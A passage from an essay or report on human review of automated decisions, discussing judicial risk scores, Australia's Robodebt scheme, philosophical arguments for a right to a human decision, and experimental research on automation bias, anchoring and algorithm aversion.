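Albright's explanation is that recommendations make some mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everybody can see the mistake, whereas jailing someone who would have behaved well goes unnoticed. A recommendation to release lets the judge blame the legislature if the release goes wrong. The results fit this explanation, but Albright didn't measure what judges were afraid of. Judges may instead have felt that they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for overriding, although the reason could be as short as "flight risk".

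If Albright is right, some of the responsibility moves from the judge to whoever sets the cut-off, even though the judge still makes the decision. Kentucky's legislators chose a cut-off that recommended lenient bail for 90% of defendants, when judges had been granting it to 32%. Voters can remove legislators, but the decorator has no such power over the bank's managers or a software supplier. The protection that a lenient recommendation gives can improve decisions where fear of a visible mistake has made people too harsh. A harsh recommendation would do the opposite, because a judge who ignored it and released someone would take a bigger risk than before.

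Experiments on how people assign blame suggest that this fear is reasonable. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors who accepted an AI system's advice to give standard care more favorably than those who rejected it. When the system advised unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice gained no similar advantage. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues found that mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if a radiologist had missed something that an AI system had flagged. Both studies used written scenarios rather than real trials, but their findings give a doctor who doubts the system a selfish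 reason to follow its advice.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of a government removing human checks. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services compared welfare payments with tax records to find people it had overpaid. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the scheme used their average income over the year, according to Information Age. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those on benefits, and would therefore seem to owe money.

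Staff used to look into such mismatches themselves. Under Robodebt, recipients had to show that the figures were wrong, and the letters didn't explain the basis of the debts, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion of unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. Mothers told the Royal Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

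The commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes its finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. But the commission also found that people bore a lot of responsibility. LSJ reports that the Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that income averaging did not comply with the legislation. The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to the department building the scheme. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached its code of conduct.

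The system followed fixed rules and did what its designers had built it to do, so this wasn't a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. The failure was in correcting the system. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal struck down income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme carried on. A successful appeal therefore protected only the person who brought it.

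A clerk who asked for payslips would have caught many of the false debts, but one instructed to apply the average would have issued the same unlawful debts by hand. BTW Media notes that later versions of the scheme involved more staff, yet the government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019.

The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted all of the recommendations, at least in principle, but The New Daily reported in April 2026 that nothing had changed on either point. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney is more positive about the wider reforms. He thinks they protect individual rights better, but argues that they do little about the structural causes.

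### Should the affected person matter more than the reviewer?

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that the debate about human oversight focuses too narrowly on whether the judge, doctor or recruiter still exercises sound judgment. Ji thinks it is at least as important whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" to mean making a big, hard-to-reverse choice in full awareness of the alternatives. Ji worries that AI can leave people with the appearance of such a choice while weakening their ability to make it. A student might pick computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the junior jobs the degree used to lead to. Most of the paper is about life choices like this one, and it offers arguments rather than experiments.

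The point still applies to the decorator. A bank might explain that paying off a credit card would bring the score under the cut-off. That is useful, but the bank is assuming that a predicted risk of default should decide the outcome. Ji would also want the decorator to be able to question the assumptions behind the score, and would want institutions to record those assumptions and give people chances to reopen decisions.

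Robodebt supports much of this. Its victims needed to know how the department had calculated their debts, and they needed someone who would listen when they said the method was wrong. The second need still requires a reviewer, because people can change a decision about them only if someone with authority considers their objection. Green's objection that appeals leave the work to those already harmed applies here too, especially to disadvantaged people, who, as Ji recognises, are the least able to withstand a bad decision. A bank that relied on complaints would hear mostly from confident applicants, so it would also need someone to investigate a sample of uncontested refusals.

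## Does it matter morally that a person decides?

Suppose the bank uses a model to refuse the decorator, but it gives clear reasons, a senior manager answers for the system, and someone with real authority hears appeals. Some philosophers and lawyers think the decorator could still have a complaint, because no person made the decision.

They give several reasons for this. One way to test each is to imagine a machine that decides at least as well as the best people. Only reasons that don't depend on outcomes would still apply.

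### Empathy and mercy

One argument for having a person decide is that whoever makes a life-changing decision should understand what it means to the person concerned. That takes empathy, and software has no feelings. Ana Maria Corrêa, Sara Garsia and Abdullah Elbi (2025), in a legal article also called *Better Together?*, give the example of a student who keeps failing exams. A teacher who talks to the student may learn about an undiagnosed disability, or about younger siblings who need looking after, and can then extend deadlines or arrange tutoring.

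The teacher finds out something useful and also cares about the student. Software could find out the same thing by asking the student, and it could offer the same extensions. If empathy matters because it leads to better decisions, the argument fails the test.

DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, argues that software couldn't match a person's moral judgment. The philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg have proposed training a system on people's judgments about who should get a donated kidney, after correcting those judgments for bias. DeVita replies that moral knowledge comes from living among other people, and that nobody can acquire it by studying past choices. A doctor sorting crash victims in an overwhelmed emergency room has to combine medical and moral considerations that keep changing, which DeVita thinks is too complex to compute.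 This objection is a prediction about what machines can do, so it would fail if a machine sorted the victims as well as the doctor.

Mercy may be different. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. A program can recommend a shorter sentence, so the claim makes more sense if a shorter sentence only counts as mercy when it comes from someone who could have insisted on the full penalty but held back out of compassion. On that reading, the claim passes the test.

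Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. This seems too hasty, since a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask someone who could grant one. Huq's doubts about empathy are harder to answer. Officials don't feel for everyone equally, so letting their feelings influence decisions more also increases the influence of their prejudices, and a prejudice spread across hundreds of officials is harder to fix than a biased model. He adds that some of the great achievements of social policy, such as Britain's National Health Service, didn't depend on officials feeling compassion.

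Mercy also has little to do with whether to approve the decorator's loan. The bank isn't punishing anyone, and a loan granted out of pity could leave the decorator with a debt they can't repay. Mercy would matter more later, if the decorator missed two payments and the bank had to decide whether to take the van.

### Standing in the other person's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people should be judged by those who could one day face judgment themselves. In a democracy citizens govern themselves, so a verdict should come from someone who lives under the same law and can think "that could have been me". An AI system doesn't meet this condition because it can't go to prison. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for AI jurors only when it has AI defendants.

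The argument passes the test by design. In their later article, the same two lawyers say the argument would hold even if machines became better than people in every utilitarian sense.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might serve in some other way. One such end is presumably restraint, since a juror who could later be on trial has a reason to want fair trials. But the voters and legislators who adopted an AI judge could also end up in front of it, so they would have much the same reason to keep it fair. They would still lose the less practical benefit of being judged by an equal.

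Human judges don't fully meet this ideal either. A judge could in theory be charged with burglary, but is much less likely to be than most defendants. Juries come closer, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the criminal jury as their main example. The argument is weaker for decisions that look less like an exercise of public power. A bank can make the decorator's life difficult, but it doesn't govern the decorator, who can also try other banks.

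### Being judged as an individual

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, because predictive models work by generalising. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive algorithms used in courts assess a defendant through patterns in a population, whereas courts have traditionally tried to evaluate the individual carefully.

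Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), goes further and says that a probability gives no information about any individual case. That can't be right, because a 9% chance of default is information about the decorator, just as a smoker's risk of cancer is information about the smoker. People generalise too. A loan officer finds signed contracts reassuring because people who have them usually get paid. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that nearly all judgments about individuals depend on generalisations like this.

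If treating the decorator as an individual means looking at more facts, software can do that too, and the argument is about outcomes. A better argument is that the decorator should face someone who is open to reasons nobody anticipated, including that the rule itself is wrong for this case. This argument for discretion matters most when the law sets an open standard, such as the best interests of a child. Huq points out that many rules make only a fixed list of facts relevant. If a benefit goes to everyone under a certain income, a moving explanation from someone just above it won't change the decision, even if a person hears it.

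Even for open standards, it isn't obvious why a human must hear the reasons for an exception, since a language model can take in an unexpected reason and recommend one. Anyone who still thinks a person should decide needs a further argument about who should hear those reasons.

### Duties that cannot be handed over

Susienka offers one. Her main argument concerns judges, doctors and others who already have duties towards particular people:

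1. Everyone has a claim to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls *recognition respect*, the respect due to people simply because they are moral agents.
2. Some decisions cut to the core of a person's life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. Here respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight". That person must endorse the decision for this individual, knowing what it will do to the individual's life, and take responsibility for it.
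3. Judges and doctors have this duty because of their roles.
4. An AI system can't bear the weight, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability. Even if it could, it wouldn't have the relationship that a doctor has with a patient.
5. A judge or doctor who leaves such a decision to AI therefore wrongs the defendant or patient, even if the decision is correct.

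None of these steps depends on people being more accurate, so the argument still applies even if a machine decides better. The argument also differs from the worry about a responsibility gap, which usually arises only after something has gone wrong.

Susienka thinks that handing decisions over also harms the people who would otherwise make them. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy depends on citizens feeling that they share responsibility for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of them may start to question the law, and automated sentencing would give fewer people reason to question it. This is plausible, but it is partly a prediction about behaviour, and she has no data on whether it happens.

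The second step of Susienka's argument may require only that someone endorse the decision, which a doctor can do after a model has proposed it. A doctor who checks the model's treatment plan, agrees with it, explains it to the patient and stands by it seems to bear the weight of the decision. Susienka worries that reviewers will feel pressure to agree, and that a signature alone won't protect anyone's dignity. Those are good reasons to give doctors time and real authority, but they don't show that doctors have to do without the model or work out the answer independently.

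Respect for patients could also be a reason to let AI decide. If a model misses fewer tumours than the doctor, a doctor who insists on deciding personally is protecting the doctor's role at the patient's expense. Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have faced biased courts may prefer an AI judge. Her claim is therefore something to weigh against accuracy. She leaves the weighing to public debate, so she doesn't say how many extra errors a human decision is worth.

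She expects the strongest cases to involve liberty, health and relationships. A loan officer has no duty of care like a doctor's, so the argument probably doesn't cover the decorator's van loan.

### The case against a right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that there should be a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and cites Huq as another advocate of one, but Huq argues against it. He goes through the possible justifications for such a right in government decisions and finds that none of them works.

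He questions, for example, whether human decisions are more dignified. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may go through someone's failings in public, rank them in a few minutes and perhaps take a dislike to them. An impersonal machine could be less humiliating.

Huq also discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story the data scientist Cathy O'Neil has told. Taylor lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq points out that if everyone in Taylor's position could get such a review, people with weak cases would ask for it too. Reviewers can't reliably tell the two groups apart, and people with money and education may be more likely to appeal. Some undeserving applicants will win, perhaps taking a benefit that a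 needier person would have received.

Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", backed by audits and better data. This would help future applicants more than it would help Taylor, who needed a home before the software could be improved. This right and individual review also support each other. Huq acknowledges that individual reviews can help uncover problems in the system, as the appeals against Robodebt did.

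The record of human decisions gives his side more support. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom. Huq cites research showing that differences between judges then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Asylum decisions can vary even more, and it is hard to see how such variation respects anyone as an individual. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombians had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one Miami immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

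Andrea Berber, in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil* (2023), describes a dilemma about using automated systems for high-stakes decisions. If these systems come to make fewer mistakes than people, using them could prevent a great deal of harm. But people could then stop being moral agents, who make choices and answer for them, and become only moral patients, to whom good or bad things happen. Keeping human agency would mean accepting preventable harm.

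The dilemma is hardest if machines take over nearly everything. Automating one bank's van loans would still leave people with plenty of moral choices, including how the bank should treat the self-employed. A loan officer who keeps the decision also keeps some moral agency, but the applicants suffer from the errors. In the earlier example, keeping the loan officers meant that ten more good borrowers in every 1,000 went without a loan, partly so that somebody else could exercise judgment. That looks hard to justify. Keeping human jurors is easier to justify, because the public shares in the agency and may value it for its own sake.

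### When people prefer a machine's moral reasoning

Recent experiments weaken the claim that software will always sound morally insensitive. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults short explanations of why an action was right or wrong. University students wrote some of the explanations, and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote the others. Before participants knew that a computer had written any of them, they rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the writer seemed. When later asked to guess which explanations came from a computer, they did better than chance.

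Students are a fairly easy comparison. Danica Dillion and colleagues, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), instead compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the column's.

These ratings show that readers find the models' moral writing convincing. They don't show that the advice was right, since readers may be rewarding clear and confident prose, or how a model would decide thousands of real cases where its choices have consequences. The ratings do count against arguments like DeVita's, which rely on machines being bad at moral reasoning, and newer models are more capable than the ones in these studies. Susienka's argument is unaffected, because she could accept that a model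 gives better moral advice than a philosopher and still deny that it can take responsibility for sentencing someone.

### What judges do with their freedom

The moral case for human reviewers is much weaker if they don't use the capacities that are supposed to justify keeping them. Evidence from two American court systems suggests that judges do sometimes apply values that a score leaves out, but that those values are not always good.

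Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. According to a summary by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But the judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The tool didn't bring the public safety gains its designers had expected.

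Young people reoffend more, so the leniency was a mistake if reoffending is all that matters. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who does the same thing. The score predicted risk and did not measure blame. Weighing blame looks like the sort of moral judgment that defenders of human review have in mind.

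Leniency doesn't always require a person, though. If Virginia wanted leniency for the young, it could have removed age from the score or told judges to discount it. A judge is harder to replace when nobody has thought to write down the reason for leniency.

In Kentucky, giving judges the same kind of freedom increased racial disparities in detention before trial. According to Lee and colleagues, Albright found that judges overrode the state's recommendation of lenient bail and set harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. The judges may have had other facts in mind, but if they treated similar people differently because of race, they were not exercising a moral capacity worth protecting.

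Showing people a score may also change how they make moral judgments. Lee and colleagues describe laboratory experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which risk assessments changed how heavily people weighed risk against other considerations. That could undermine a policy's goals even when the predictions became more accurate. A judge who sees "high risk" on a file might think less about the defendant's children or job without deciding that they matter less.

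### What the people affected want

People sometimes prefer human decisions even when the results are much worse. Huq describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a very effective model for finding defective water pipes under pressure from residents. The city went back to relying on human decisions and found far fewer defective pipes. In other settings, people prefer the machine. When a recruitment firm let job applicants choose, most picked an AI interviewer.

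Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* refers to research on a "human-AI fairness gap", in which people see human judges as fairer than AI ones. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports this gap in two experiments with ordinary people. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that was easier to interpret. It seemed to come mostly from beliefs that a human judge would be more accurate and thorough, and less from doubts about whether an AI judge would treat people with dignity or let them have their say.

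That is a problem for the dignity argument. If people prefer human judges mainly because they expect better decisions, that preference might fade as they come to trust the machines. Susienka could still be right, since people can fail to notice a wrong done to them, but the fairness gap doesn't clearly support her argument.

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested what a human presence does for customers of a large German savings bank. The bank was thinking of letting customers invest in personal loans to other people. The experiment had two stages:

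1. The researchers trained a model to predict defaults, which it did with 73% accuracy. Then 27 bankers made their own recommendations about a set of loans, saw the model's risk assessments, and gave final recommendations. The bankers often disagreed with the model, but their final advice was about as accurate as the model's.
2. Customers visiting two branches received €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. They decided once without advice and once with it. Some received the model's advice, some received advice from "a banker working with AI", and some received that same advice described as coming from a banker, with no mention of AI. The researchers analysed the decisions of 130 customers.

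Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when they knew a banker had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. The difference was clearest for riskier loans. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker involved and 68% without. The advice was mostly good, and Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' final payoffs were about 45% higher when a banker was involved.

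The customers didn't seem to think a banker and an AI together gave better advice, because they followed the advice about as often when they believed the banker had worked alone. A follow-up online experiment pointed to emotional trust, meaning people felt more comfortable with advice that involved a person.

The experiment shows that a human presence can help people accept good advice. It can't show that people want a human to judge them, because these customers were choosing investments and nobody was deciding whether they deserved anything. The bankers also increased customers' trust without making the advice more accurate, and Yang and colleagues warn that where the AI is unreliable, the same trust could lead customers to follow bad advice. A bank could exploit this by putting a banker's name on recommendations that the banker had barely read.

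## Why do people miss the machine's mistakes?

A loan officer can have the time and authority to review a score, and want to treat the decorator fairly, but still not notice that the score is wrong. Psychologists have studied this problem, which they call *automation bias*, since the 1990s, at first mostly in aviation. It is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss problems the system misses, even when there is evidence that the system is wrong.

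Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong advice. The model recommends refusing the decorator because of a mistyped income, and the officer refuses although the correct tax return is in the file. In an *error of omission*, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. The model approves an applicant whose bank statements show heavy gambling, and the officer sees no warning and never opens the statements.

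### The flight-simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known early experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the correct button. There were 100 of these events over eight trials.

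Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right, so the students could have caught every error by glancing at the instruments.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not flag, while students without an aid missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

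But the aid improved the students' overall performance, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. With it, they gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have had to be wrong on more than about a fifth of events to do more harm than good.

The students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain these errors. Those who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map.

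Professional pilots did no better in a related test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots on simulated flights shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they could have checked five other indicators. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

A loan officer has a harder job in one respect, because no gauge in the file shows whether the decorator will repay.

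### Attention, trust and rare errors

In their review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that both kinds of error depend heavily on how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do looks less often at the one a machine seems to be handling. This is partly sensible, since checking a reliable system takes time away from other work. But each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one feels safer, a pattern psychologists call *learned carelessness*.

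An experiment that Parasuraman ran with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993 supports this account. After about 20 minutes, people who were doing several tasks at once were much worse at spotting a system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When monitoring the system was their only task, they caught failures well in both cases.

Making people look at the evidence doesn't fully solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey describe people who followed wrong advice after looking at the information that contradicted it, apparently without taking it in. A log showing that an officer opened the tax return therefore doesn't prove the officer thought about it.

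Rare errors are also harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Checking loan files isn't the same as searching pictures, but if the effect carries over, officers would probably catch a smaller share of the model's errors as the model improved. The earlier calculation assumed that they catch 30% however many there are, so it would be too favourable to review.

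In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described much of this problem in factories and power plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Citing research on vigilance, Bainbridge says that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a screen where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

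Taking over is hard too. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but has had little chance to practise. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills. The best systems rarely need anyone to step in, so they may need the most spending on training.

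Bainbridge also points to a problem that practice can't solve. If a company uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough for the task, the person checking the computer has no good basis for deciding which of its outputs to accept. She calls the checker's job an "impossible task".

This applies only partly to lending. A loan officer doesn't have to act within seconds and can look things up. The officer can also catch a mistyped income without being better than the model at predicting defaults. But an officer who is expected to challenge the prediction itself needs to know which applicants tend to repay, and someone who has only ever approved a model's recommendations has had little chance to learn that.

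### Anchors and the cost of disagreeing

A number or verdict can also influence people who are paying attention. People start from the first figure they see and don't move far enough away from it, which psychologists call *anchoring*.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI system assessed the first two defendants correctly and the third incorrectly. Half the participants judged each defendant before seeing the system's assessment, and half judged afterwards. In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first reached the conclusion that the witness statements supported, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the system's wrong assessment first.

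When participants had to confirm or change the system's wrong assessment, only 25 of the 150 kept it. But just 58 gave the right answer, and the other 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. That looks more like anchoring than obedience, though some of the statements were ambiguous. When Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people and clearer statements, judgments again shifted towards the wrong assessment when people saw it first.

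The same influence helps when the system is right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of the people who saw the correct assessments first got both of those cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. So hiding the score until the officer has decided can prevent some mistakes but cause others.

Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing. An officer who reviews forty files an hour has ninety seconds to find evidence against a recommendation and write down a reason. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman, Christoph Kern and Frauke Kreuter tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 people checking AI suggestions in a labelling task. People who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bank that demands written reasons only for overrides may likewise lead its officers to accept more wrong recommendations.

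Making people answer for their decisions can reduce these errors. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer of them when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The evidence from professionals is weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

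Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability can also lead to worse decisions, because people sometimes try to anticipate what the person they answer to would prefer. An officer whose manager trusts the model might agree with it for that reason, whereas the students in 2000 had no such manager.

### What happens when people can adjust the answer

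In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested what people do when they can change a recommendation. They gave 292 people in Switzerland short profiles of 20 American school students and asked them to predict each student's percentile rank in a national maths test. Participants chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were about equally accurate. For some participants, the recommendation automatically became their answer, while the others could change it.

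Letting people change the model's recommendation increased how often they chose the model by 7 percentage points, from 66%. They also felt more confident in their answers, but those answers were slightly worse, off by an average of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4.

Participants changed 63% of the recommendations. They were about as likely to change a recommendation from the model as one from another person, but they made smaller changes to the model's, which Sele and Chugunova interpret as automation bias.

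Participants also changed the least accurate recommendations less often, and by smaller amounts, than the others. They changed 60% of recommendations that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they made changes, they moved the badly wrong recommendations by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake".

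The participants saw the same nine facts about each student as the model did, so inattention probably isn't the main reason they missed its mistakes. The worst errors presumably involved students who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and nothing on the screen would have revealed that. A loan officer who sees only what the model saw has the same problem.

The loss of accuracy was also small, and most participants were students with no expertise in predicting test scores. The experiment is better evidence that letting people intervene can reassure them without improving decisions than that it makes decisions much worse.

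### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting automated advice even where following it would give better results. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive people's mistakes more easily than the model's.

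Other researchers have found the reverse. Sele and Chugunova describe an experiment by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore in which 88% of participants chose advice from an algorithm over advice from a person. Part of the explanation seems to be whether people have seen the model perform. Sele and Chugunova never told their own participants how accurate the predictions were, so no participant saw the model fail. In the 2015 experiments, too, people who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent.

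The same officer could therefore trust a model too much for a year, see it approve a borrower who defaults spectacularly, and then trust it too little. Neither attitude would help the officer identify which recommendations are wrong.

Prejudice can have a similar effect. *Selective adherence* means following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs and ignoring it otherwise. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people agreed more with an algorithm when it predicted a high risk of reoffending for Black defendants or a low risk for white ones.

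Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested the idea in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one’s job?* summarises their research as showing that officials can become biased towards algorithmic advice or follow it selectively. The results were more mixed than that:

- In the first experiment, 605 people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert.
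- In the second, 904 people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, but again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.
- In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed neither pattern. They took part soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

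So selective adherence may have more to do with how people take advice in general than with machines. It still matters for human review, because it can lead the same reviewer to reject good advice and accept bad advice. Suppose 100 self-employed people apply for loans and all of them would repay. The model approves 80 and wrongly refuses 20. A loan officer who thinks self-employed people are unreliable overturns ten of the approvals but only one of the refusals, so approvals fall from 80 to 71. That belief made the officer trust the model too little in ten cases and too much in nineteen.

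Telling this officer to trust the model less would therefore lead to more overrides like the ten bad ones. Advice to trust it more would save those ten loans but wouldn't help with the nineteen. The officer needs a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones that doesn't depend on the belief.

### Fluent explanations

Most of this research used scores, alarms and short verdicts. A language model can add a paragraph of reasons, which could help the officer find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

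*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, classes risks to human autonomy as systemic. According to the report, early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias.

A language model's explanations can make people more likely to miss its mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers if the model gave sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), found that longer explanations made people more confident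 in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate.

Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to a review of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). If the explanation is "Refused because declared income is £3,400", the officer can compare the figure with the tax return. "The applicant's business appears vulnerable to a downturn" sounds thoughtful but gives the officer nothing to check. The same review cites recent research in which fluent help from a language model left people feeling that they understood a lot when they had learned very little.

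A fluent summary may also make errors of omission more likely. If it leaves out the decorator's signed contracts, nothing in the text looks wrong, and the officer can find out only by opening the original documents. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed said that people very rarely opened interview transcripts to check.

A bank might try having a second language model do the checking. That model wouldn't get bored, but it could have its own version of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that look for security flaws in code rely too much on another program's assurances.

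### Do training and warnings help?

Teaching people about automation bias can reduce some errors. In an experiment that Skitka reports, 144 students used a flight simulator with an automated aid, alone or in pairs, after one of three kinds of training. Students given the normal training, which said they could check the aid's instructions, followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Telling students that they *must* check made no significant difference. Those who also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59.

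None of the training reduced errors of omission. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction didn't reduce either kind of error, nor did adding a second crew member. The training result makes some sense, because a student who knows about automation bias can double-check an instruction when it appears, but nothing appears when the aid misses an event. To catch the event, the student has to keep watching all the time, which people are bad at.

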